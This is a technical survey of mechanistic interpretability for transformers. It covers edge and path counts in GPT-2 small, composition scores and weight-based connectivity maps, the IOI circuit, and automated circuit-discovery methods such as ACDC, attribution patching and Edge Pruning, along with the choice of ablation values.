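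The number of edges within positions grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the number of edges between positions grows with the square of the number of tokens. By the same arithmetic, edges between positions become the majority in GPT-2 small once a prompt exceeds about 150 tokens. At the model's maximum of 1,024 tokens, there would be 226 million edges between positions and 33 million within them. Most circuit studies use prompts of a sentence or two, which have more edges within positions than between them.

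Leaving positions out makes the graph smaller but can hide edges. If an edge raises the score of the right answer at one position and lowers it at another, the two effects may cancel when summed. Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges by estimated importance for IOI, once allowing effects to cancel across positions and once preventing it. The top 1% of edges in the two rankings differed in 17% of their entries, whereas lists made by the same method from different samples of prompts differed in only about 4%.

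A graph that includes token positions is hard to apply across prompts, because the fifth token of one prompt may have nothing to do with the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans and draw one set of nodes per span. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" is the subject, and "Black Plague" would fill the same span in another prompt even though it has more tokens. The resulting graph depends on the choice of spans as well as on the model.

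Replacing MLPs with individual neurons enlarges the graph far more. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLPs, so a single edge between two MLPs becomes 3,072 × 3,072, or 9.4 million, pairs of neurons. With 66 such edges, the model has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers, not counting connections with heads or separate token positions. Each pair has a virtual weight. These virtual weights are far from independent, since they are all computed from at most 57 million actual weights in the MLPs, but the architecture doesn't force any of them to be zero.

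### Edges and paths

A path is a series of connected edges from the embedding to the unembedding. Paths far outnumber edges because each edge can be part of many paths.

In GPT-2 small, a path can enter a layer's attention through any of 36 head inputs or skip attention, which makes 37 options. It can then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 37 × 2 = 74 ways through one layer, and since the choices in different layers are independent, the number of paths through all 12 layers is

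$$74^{12} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{22}$$

The two-layer model above has $8^2 = 64$ paths along its 23 edges. If GPT-2 small had 24 layers instead of 12, it would have about four times as many edges, 134,245, while the number of paths would be squared, to about $7 \times 10^{44}$. At a thousand ablations per second, testing every edge of the 12-layer model once would take about half a minute, and testing every path would take about 850 billion years.

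These paths are possible routes of influence. Unlike the paths of a model with fixed attention patterns and no MLPs, they are not terms in a sum. Nearly all of them are long. The average path passes through about 18 components, and only 444 paths pass through exactly one. Circuit studies mostly describe short paths, such as the one through two heads in induction. The count alone doesn't show whether the long paths carry much signal.

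Small changes to the graph can greatly change the number of paths. Running heads and MLPs in parallel removes only 0.4% of the edges, but a path can then pass through either a head or an MLP in each layer, not both. This leaves 36 + 1 + 1 = 38 ways through a layer and about $9 \times 10^{18}$ paths, roughly 3,000 times fewer. Edge counts alone therefore understate how much parallel blocks simplify the possible computations.

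A circuit defined by its edges also can't select paths one at a time. Suppose components A and B both write to C, and D and E both read from C. A circuit that keeps these four edges allows routes from A to D, A to E, B to D and B to E. If the behaviour depends only on the routes from A to D and from B to E, no subset of the edges allows just those two. Separating them requires splitting C into two copies, one that receives A's signal and passes its output to D, and one that receives B's and passes its output to E. This makes the explanation more precise but enlarges the graph, and repeating the split for every component would turn the list of edges back into a list of paths.

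## Reading connections from the weights

A component may read much of what one earlier component adds to the residual stream and almost nothing of what another adds. Counting edges ignores this difference, but the virtual weights between two components show it. Researchers can compute these weights without running the model, and have used them to rank the edges of a transformer's graph, sometimes without first choosing a behaviour to explain.

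### The composition score

To compare many pairs, one needs a single number for each. Elhage and colleagues divided the size of the virtual weights by the sizes of the two matrices that produce them. With $W$ for the writer's output matrix and $R$ for the reader's input matrix, the composition score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\, \lVert W \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two heads, $W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $R$ is the later head's QK matrix for key composition, the transpose of that matrix for query composition, and the later head's OV matrix for value composition.

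The singular value decomposition makes the score easier to interpret. It splits a matrix into components that each read one direction and write one direction, with a certain strength. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared strength on its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ the share of the writer's on its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two directions. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that

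$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

(The IOI study's first author is a different Wang.) $C^2$ is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines. In a stream with $d$ dimensions, a random direction has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, so rotating one component's directions at random gives $C^2$ an average of exactly $1/d$, whatever the strengths. For GPT-2 small, with $d = 768$, this corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

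Take a stream with four dimensions, one writer and two possible readers:

| Share of squared strength on direction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reader A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reader B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Reader A shares only direction 1 with the writer, so $C^2 = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, well above the chance level of 0.25. Reader B shares only direction 2. It reads mostly from that direction, but the writer writes little to it, so its $C^2$ is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$.

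A score of 1 is possible only if both components use the same single direction. Attention heads spread their strength over up to 64 directions, so their scores are much lower. If two heads in GPT-2 small used the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, $C^2$ would be 1/64 and $C$ would be 0.125.

### Narrow channels between particular heads

The score picked out the induction circuit in small attention-only models but worked less well in GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to pairs of heads from the IOI circuit that were already known to interact, and these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore split one head of each pair into its 64 components and scored each component against the other head.

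The result was much clearer for the inhibition heads, which turn later heads' attention away from the repeated name, and mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from 0), which copies a name to the output. One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components. Each of the other three inhibition heads also had a dominant component. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

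To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted single components from the weights. They measured the mover head's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. Deleting an inhibition head's dominant component usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, though it had little effect in head 7.3. Keeping only the dominant channel component in each inhibition head lowered the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component that each head writes most strongly lowered it to 0.04. Evidently, a later head does not always use the strongest output of an earlier one.

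In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of its channel direction, so that the prompt could no longer influence it. Changing the multiple made the mover head avoid either the first name or the second, regardless of which was correct, so the channel carries a name's position in the list rather than the name itself. One direction wasn't enough for longer lists, but three inhibition components together could select among more items. When the researchers set these components according to the correct answer's position in the list, GPT-2 small's accuracy at naming the missing one of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. Beyond nine or ten objects, the regions of settings that selected each item became small and fragmented.

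Copying the contents of the inhibition channels between minimally different IOI prompts removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name but reversed the answer in only 35% of cases. The channels therefore carry much of the signal but don't fully control the output.

The method failed for key composition. No component stood out between head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and induction head 5.5. One possible reason is that a previous-token head has to convey more information than an inhibition head. It has to indicate which of about 50,000 tokens came before, while an inhibition head only has to indicate the first name or the second, for which one direction is enough. If the previous-token signal is spread over many directions, the lack of a narrow channel doesn't mean that the connection is weak.

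### A map of every pair

Wang computed the composition score for every pair of components in seven models, counting each MLP neuron as a component. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion, but scoring all the pairs in Pythia-6.9B took only 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. For each pair of heads, Wang also derived the exact mean and standard deviation that $C^2$ would have if the two heads kept their strengths but had random orientations. The table gives the percentage of head pairs whose $C^2$ is at least two standard deviations above that mean, and the percentage at least two below it.

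| Model | Key: above / below | Query: above / below | Value: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

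In each model, between 70% and 89% of head pairs differ from chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. In pairs below chance, the later head mostly reads directions that the earlier one doesn't write. Most pairs are below chance for value composition in nearly every model, which fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that two-head paths contribute little.

The Pythia figures for keys and queries need some caution because these models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the matrix between them changes with the distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues consider this an obstacle to calculating the two scores at all. Wang's formula multiplies the query and key matrices without the rotation.

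Before training, only 2 to 3% of pairs lay beyond two standard deviations on either side, as expected. By step 1,000 of Pythia-160m's training, 61% of pairs scored above chance for key composition and 73% for query composition, and almost none scored below. Pairs below chance became common only between steps 1,000 and 4,000. For value composition, the share of pairs below chance rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 63% at the end of training. Pythia-2.8B followed the same order. Perhaps heads first learn to use the same directions and only later learn not to overlap.

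Most of these differences from chance are statistically clear but not large. For heads 4.7 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small, a score of zero would lie 36 standard deviations below the chance mean. One standard deviation is thus 1/36 of the chance level, so a $C^2$ about 6% above chance counts as different. The pair's actual score is 15.7 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.043, compared with 0.036 at chance. Chance scores vary so little because $C^2$ for two heads averages over as many as 64 × 64 squared cosines.

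### Dense or sparse, depending on the baseline

If every pair at least two standard deviations above chance counted as an edge, GPT-2 small would have about 13,400 edges among its heads, or 47% of the possible 28,512. Wang instead looked for pairs that stand out from other trained pairs. Wang sorted the candidate edges into 33 groups by kind of composition and number of layers between the heads, then measured how far each score lay above its group's median. The cut-off is corrected for testing many pairs at once, so at most 5% of the selected edges should be ordinary members of their groups. This leaves 1,051 edges, or 3.7% of those possible.

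Training gives heads common preferences, such as reading the token embedding, so a typical pair of heads is no longer oriented at random. A pair can therefore differ clearly from chance and still be unremarkable among trained pairs.

But the second baseline assumes that most pairs in a group have no special connection. If half the pairs carried useful signals, their scores would help set the group's normal level, and the procedure would still select only the highest few. Wang acknowledges this problem for the embedding, which nearly every head reads, and doesn't select edges there. I would therefore treat the 1,051 edges as a list of outliers, not as an estimate of how many connections GPT-2 small has. The list also depends on the choice of statistics, since using each group's mean and standard deviation instead of outlier-resistant estimates would remove 61% of the edges.

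Connections between individual neurons look sparse even compared with random orientation. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine between what one writes and what the other reads. Most of GPT-2 small's 623 million pairs are close to chance, but 140,927 of them (about 0.02%) have a cosine above 0.2, where chance would produce about 14, and 2,066 are above 0.5, where chance would produce none. Part of the contrast with heads is statistical, because a single cosine varies far more by chance than an average of thousands, and averaging hides small preferences.

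The baseline also affects how far connections seem to reach. Wang selected at least one edge for about 6% of head pairs one to five layers apart, but for 11 to 14% of those seven or more layers apart. Each distance has its own median, so distant pairs produce more outliers but don't necessarily have higher scores. When the baseline is random orientation, the pairs that score above chance in GPT-2 small are concentrated in layers 2 to 6, where heads write to the next one to three layers. Heads in layer 0 are an exception, since they score above chance with heads in layers 10 and 11.

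Wang then used a standard algorithm to divide the graph of selected edges into communities, groups of heads with more edges within them than between them. It found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least 8 of the 12 layers. The boundaries aren't sharp, since the share of edge weight inside communities was only 0.28 higher than random connections would give, and repeated runs agreed well but not perfectly. In all ten runs, though, the five main induction heads were in the same community as two of the three name-mover heads from the IOI circuit.

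### Other measures of overlap

The composition score gives most weight to each head's strongest directions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, ignore the strengths and measure only how far the two sets of directions overlap. For two heads with $m$ directions each, their measure is

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

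where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matched directions. If the heads share some directions exactly and the rest are perpendicular, PK is the number shared. Readers A and B in the example above both get a PK of 1, which is also the chance level for two planes in four dimensions.

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by each measure and checked whether the highest pairs contained the 36 heads with labelled roles in IOI. PK had an average precision of 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would get about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels. PK also did better than the composition score in two other small models, but two general measures of matrix similarity beat both for value composition in GPT-2 small. The labels cover only one task, and a high-scoring pair without labelled heads may well matter for another.

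PK and the composition score agree well over all pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop is inevitable, because this selection leaves out the many pairs that are low on both measures. But a drawn graph shows only these top pairs, so the choice of measure can change most of its edges. The composition score is often high for heads in widely separated layers, such as 1 and 11, so some of the long links in Wang's map may also come from the measure.

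Both measures detect the connection that Merullo and colleagues could not reduce to a few components. For each of the five induction heads, head 4.11 has the highest key-composition score of any head that writes to it. PK also ranks links from previous-token heads to induction heads highly.

Neither measure accounts for which directions the model's activations use. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compare the heads within one layer of a small four-layer model, weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Compared with random matrices given the same weighting, the directions that different heads read overlapped about as much or slightly less, and the directions they wrote overlapped about as much or slightly more.

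This result isn't directly comparable with Wang's, although the two look very different. Bushnaq and colleagues compared readers with readers and writers with writers because all the heads were in one layer. Their similarity measure also has a different scale. Without the weighting by activations, its chance level is 0.143, compared with 0.0013 for $C^2$ in a stream of the same width. Their method shows why the random baseline matters, because unrelated heads can appear to overlap when activations vary mostly along a few directions.

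### Possible and actual communication

Wang says the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic". A high score means the reader would pick up a signal if the writer sent one along its main directions. Whether this happens depends on what the writer receives, where it attends and what other components add to the stream.

In GPT-2 small, for example, head 8.3 has a channel to mover head 9.9 that the model hardly uses for the IOI task. Merullo and colleagues searched for new connections to head 9.9 and found that one component of head 8.3 had the strongest composition with head 9.9's QK matrix. Forcing head 8.3's output along that component's direction changed head 9.9's attention on IOI prompts, but deleting the component changed the attention difference by less than 0.01. In other text, head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could come next, such as "pork" after "eating", so the channel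 may serve another purpose. Attempts to confirm this by steering gave inconsistent results.

A low score doesn't rule out communication either. Suppose a writer and a reader each put 1% of their squared strength on a shared direction. This adds only 0.0001 to $C^2$, less than a tenth of the chance level in GPT-2 small. But the writer may still send a large signal along that direction if its input is large there. Yamagiwa and colleagues found low overlap for some links in the published IOI circuit, including those from repeated-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads.

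There is some direct evidence that the model uses the connections involving neurons. On ordinary text, the activations of neuron pairs with a cosine above 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Wang also ranked neurons by their scores with the five induction heads and ablated the top 1,000, or 2.7% of GPT-2 small's neurons. This removed 19.5% of the model's ability to copy repeated text, whereas ablating random neurons from the same layers removed almost none.

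Wang's main test concerned the community that contains the induction heads. Each prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Wang measured copying by how much lower the model's loss was on the second half than on the first. Wang then fixed the chosen heads' outputs at their averages and compared the effect with that of doing the same to random sets of heads from the same layers.

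| Heads ablated | Number | Copying lost | Random sets: median | Random sets: highest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Community without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The last row is less striking than it looks, because ablating the five induction heads alone has a large effect and a random set rarely contains many of them. The row above it is better evidence that the map found something new. Ablating the other 25 heads, with the main induction heads left intact, removed 72.9% of copying. Ablating only head 4.11 or only the remaining 24 heads had much less effect, and one random set had a larger effect than the 24. Presumably some of the 24 can compensate when head 4.11 is missing.

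The results for other models are mixed. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the community removed 93.4% of copying, compared with 2.0% for random sets. In GPT-Neo, random sets from the same layers removed 97.1%, so the test provides little evidence there. Pythia-2.8B's community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, too many to find a separate set of the same size in the same layers. Ablating this community removed 97.1% of copying, while ablating the same number of heads from outside it, regardless of layer, removed only 2.9%.

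Wang also combined the scores of all heads to find directions that many of them share, and chose two that carry mainly information about position. Deleting these two directions from the stream removed 82 to 96% of copying in six models. However, the deletion damaged far more than copying in the three Pythia models. Their loss on ordinary text rose by at least 8 nats, which means the probability of the correct next token typically fell by a factor of about 3,000. The loss rose less in the GPT-2 models, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats.

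None of these ablations tests an individual edge of the map. Fixing a head's output cuts all its outgoing edges at once, including those that the map leaves out. The community result therefore supports the grouping of heads, but some of the 1,051 edges could be wrong without changing that result. Checking them requires cutting one edge at a time while the model runs.

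## Finding the edges that a behaviour uses

Researchers first tested edges by hand, one at a time, but several algorithms can now search the whole graph for the edges a particular behaviour uses.

### Testing one edge

The test needs two prompts that differ only in the information of interest. For IOI, the clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and the corrupted one "When Alice and Tom went to the shop, Kate gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt has the same grammar, but no name occurs twice, so neither Alice nor Tom is clearly the right answer.

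Activation patching runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's output with the output it had on the corrupted prompt. This cuts all of the component's outgoing edges at once, so testing a single edge requires passing the replacement to only one of the later components that read the output. Wang and colleagues call their version of this single-edge method path patching.

Take the edge from inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9 at the last token:

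1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save head 8.6's output, $\tilde{y}$.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save head 8.6's output, $y$, and the stream that head 9.9 reads, $x$.
3. Compute a new query for head 9.9 from $x - y + \tilde{y}$.
4. Run the clean prompt again with this query in place, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Head 9.9 keeps its normal keys and values, and the other heads that read from head 8.6 still receive its normal output. If the logit difference falls, the edge was helping to raise the logit for "Mary" relative to the alternative.

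In the third step, Wang and colleagues hold the other heads fixed but recompute the MLPs. The change in head 8.6 therefore also alters the output of the layer 8 MLP, and head 9.9 receives both changes. Their "direct" path thus includes routes through MLPs, which the full computational graph counts as separate edges. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Every test on the same pair can reuse the first two runs, so each further writer requires two more runs.

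### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching each head's path to the logits at the last token. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, lowered the logit difference most, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. To check that the name movers copy names, they passed the vectors of various names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

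Next, they patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the inhibition heads, stood out. Patching the paths into the inhibition heads' inputs led them to the heads that detect the repeated name, and going back one more step led them to the previous-token heads.

| Heads | Number | Where they attend | What they act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | From the word after the first "John" to the first "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
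| Repeated-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Values or keys of the inhibition heads |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Values or keys of the inhibition heads |
| Inhibition | 4 | From the last token to the second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| Name movers | 3 | From the last token to "Mary" | Output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | From the last token to "Mary" | Output, against the name they attend to |
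| Backup name movers | 8 | Varies | Output, mainly when the name movers are ablated |

The induction heads here indicate where the first "John" was, rather than copying the word after it to the output as they usually do.

The inhibition heads pass on two signals, the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs from altered prompts. The logit difference was normally 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when only the name signal was reversed, to −0.99 when only the position signal was reversed, and to −3.16 when both were. Position therefore matters more than the name, which agrees with the narrow channels that Merullo and colleagues later found in the weights.

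The circuit suggests that the model relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so in only 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

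### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this backward search into an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC measures damage by the KL divergence, which is zero if the circuit gives the same next-token probabilities as the full model and grows as the probabilities differ more.

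ACDC starts with the full graph and visits the readers in order, from the unembedding back towards the embedding. For each reader, it tests the incoming edges one by one, replacing the value each edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt and running the model. If the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge and runs all later tests on the smaller graph. A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

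Conmy and colleagues tried this on Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so almost any completion gives a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five component types in the manual circuit.

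The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. If ACDC removes 30,000 edges with $\tau = 0.001$, the rule alone would allow the KL divergence to rise by as much as 30. The order of the tests can matter too. If two edges carry the same signal, removing the first does little harm because the second remains, so ACDC keeps whichever edge it tests last. Conmy and colleagues found that the order had an effect in one of their experiments.

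Time is the larger problem, because every edge needs its own run over the whole set of prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues found that this took 5.2 hours on GPT-2 small with 200 IOI prompts, or about 0.6 seconds per edge. CodeLlama-13B's graph would take about 26 days even at that speed, and each run of the larger model is much slower.

### Attribution patching: estimating all edges at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate runs with an estimate. Let $M$ be the metric, such as the logit difference, and $x_i$ the input of reader $i$. Patching the edge from writer $j$ changes this input by $\tilde{y}_j - y_j$. If the change is small enough for $M$ to respond in proportion, then

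$$\Delta M \approx (\tilde{y}_j - y_j)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, gives $\partial M / \partial x_i$ for every reader. For each batch of prompts, EAP therefore needs only a clean run, a corrupted run and a backward pass, however many edges the graph has. It then ranks the edges by the size of their estimates and keeps the top few hundred or thousand.

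The estimate fails where the model's response is far from proportional to the change, and softmax is a common cause. Suppose a head can attend to two positions. On the clean prompt, the score for "Mary" is 4 higher than the score for the other position, which gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.98. On the corrupted prompt, the scores are equal and the weight is 0.50, so patching would lower the weight by 0.48. But the softmax curve is almost flat near the clean value, with a slope of about 0.018, so the fall estimated from the gradient is only 0.07.

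The variant EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several inputs, which mix the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions. In the softmax example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points predicts the correct fall of 0.48. The result is less exact in a real model, because mixing the embeddings changes every component at once. Each input needs its own forward and backward pass, so using five takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP, which is still very little compared with ACDC.

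### Edge Pruning: learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues) adjusts all edges together, whereas ACDC and EAP evaluate them individually. It gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1, so that a reader can receive a mixture of the writer's clean and corrupted outputs. Gradient descent changes the masks while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty for keeping too many edges.

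A mask of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any circuit, so the masks must end up near 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues add random noise to each mask's underlying parameter, squash and stretch the result to lie between −0.1 and 1.1, and then clip it to between 0 and 1. This sets many masks to exactly 0 or 1 while still letting gradient descent adjust the parameters. After training, they use a cut-off to round the remaining values to 0 or 1. Very small circuits were hard to reach with edge masks alone, so the method also learns a mask for each writer, which can switch off all of that writer's outgoing edges together.

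On GPT-2 small, this takes 3,000 training steps with 32 prompts each. The number of steps does not depend on the number of edges, although each step takes longer in a larger model. Bhaskar and colleagues could therefore apply the method to CodeLlama-13B, where each circuit took about 35 hours to find on 32 H100 graphics processors. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)".

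| Edges kept, of 3,872,820 | Accuracy with instructions only | Accuracy with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| 1,041 (found with instructions) | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| 1,464 (found with worked examples) | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| 653 (shared by both) | 72.50% | 68.25% |

(The total equals the 3,877,661 edges of the standard formula minus the 4,841 that leave the embedding.)

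Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find it. But the first circuit gives a different answer from the full model on 10% of prompts and the second on 9%, so the circuits match the model less closely than their accuracy suggests. There are only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

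A circuit of a thousand edges is still hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues tentatively suggest that one pair of heads works together to evaluate the expression. The first head attends from the operator ("and" or "or") to the value before it, and the second attends from the value after the operator back to the operator. What the rest of the circuit does is still unknown.

### How the methods compare

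In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates. Each method kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, or roughly 1,100.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

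For comparison, choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, according to Bhaskar and colleagues. Edge Pruning's advantage was smaller on simpler tasks. With a single IOI template, or when the model only had to choose between "he" and "she", all three methods did similarly well unless the circuits were very small.

But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP is better than ACDC at recovering known circuits, even though EAP's estimates fit the effects of actual patching poorly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.27 on the task of completing a Python function's documentation. The paper's explanation is that a circuit depends more on the ranking of the edges than on the exact size of their effects.

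The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. EAP scores each edge with all the others intact, so its top 1,100 edges may include most of those that researchers found by hand and still work badly as a circuit once the other 31,000 are cut. Agreement with a manual circuit isn't very reliable evidence. Conmy and colleagues, who used it as their main test, warn that the manual circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. I would give more weight to the KL divergence, which at least measures whether the circuit works.

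These comparisons did not include EAP-IG. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP-IG is generally the strongest automated method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025 to test such methods on common tasks. EAP-IG is a gradient method that needs little compute, so it is a sensible first choice today, and plain EAP's poor result on IOI is not a reason to avoid it.

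Another weakness of learned masks is that the search can create an ability instead of finding one. Wei and colleagues learned masks for both the edges and the individual weights of two speech models, and kept between 0.3% and 7% of the edges. Their circuit in Wav2Vec 2.0 told 24 consonants apart with 81.2% accuracy, compared with 48.1% for the full model with a trained classifier on top. Because the circuit did so much better than the model, it can't be a faithful account of what the model does.

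Wei and colleagues then searched for circuits in networks with random weights and a random classifier. These circuits were about 57% accurate on consonants, compared with about 4% for guessing. The trained models' circuits did better, so training contributes, but much of the accuracy can come from choosing the masks, probably mostly because there are masks on millions of individual weights. Edge Pruning has far fewer masks and aims to match the model's own outputs, but it would still be useful to test it on random weights.

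### Routes between token positions

Attribution patching adapts fairly easily to Haklay and colleagues' position-aware graph. An ordinary edge's score is a sum with one term per position, so one can keep the terms separate. The edges through which attention moves information between positions need their own scores.

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) searched only for links between token positions. They trained small ten-layer transformers to find a given digit of a number in another base. For example, given the number 255, base 16 and digit position 0, the model should answer 15. They treated the attention from one token to another in one layer as a single edge, without distinguishing between heads.

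The search begins at the two positions that produce the answer. For each earlier token, it blocks attention to that token in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on, and measures how often the model still gives the exact answer. It keeps the route only if the first drop in accuracy exceeds 2 percentage points. It extends the route to deeper layers as long as blocking them causes further drops of more than a fifth of the first. Any token it keeps becomes a new destination, and the search continues from there.

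Averaged over three models, the resulting circuit kept 20.25% of the candidate edges. With attention from anything outside the circuit blocked, it gave the exact answer 93.40% of the time, compared with 99.83% for the full models. Even with this loss of accuracy, the circuit is far from tiny, and some of its edges may be unnecessary. The search always keeps an unbroken range of layers starting at layer 0, but blocking layer 0 alone on the route from the digit position to the answer had no effect. Darade and Thorat don't claim that the circuit is minimal.

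The routes were at least stable. Of the 18 token pairs that appeared in any of the three circuits, 17 appeared in all three. Darade and Thorat repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds in each model, and 21 of the 27 resulting circuits contained all 17 pairs.

They then tested what one of these routes carries. At the token for the digit position, a linear readout could almost perfectly recover the number divided by the relevant power of the base, which suggested that the model computes this quotient there and sends it on. To check, they replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from this token with those from another prompt. If the other prompt had a different number or a different base, the answer never changed. If it had a different digit position, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carries the digit position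 and not the quotient, which even a correct list of edges would not have shown.

### The replacement value

The results of all these methods depend on what replaces the missing signal. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes the component's information about the prompt, which is the effect one wants to measure. It can also distort what later components compute, for example by indicating that "Tom" occurred twice in a sentence about John and Mary, or by producing a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

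To reduce the second effect, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant vector that does the least damage on average. They find this vector by gradient descent. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt does less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and the best constant does no more damage than that average.

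The table compares six replacement values for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI. The middle column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a percentage of the damage from each method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from patching with a corrupted version of the same prompt, where 1 is perfect agreement.

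| Replacement value | Optimal damage as a share of this damage | Rank correlation with corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output on a random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over ordinary prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output on a corrupted version of the prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The typical component appears about nine times as important when its output is replaced with zeros as when it is replaced with the optimal constant. The order of importance also changes, so a search that removes the least important components first would remove different ones. Patching with a corrupted prompt comes close to optimal ablation because most of the sentence stays the same, but someone has to design a suitable corrupted prompt for each task. Li and Janson report that optimal ablation also leads to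 smaller circuits with lower loss.

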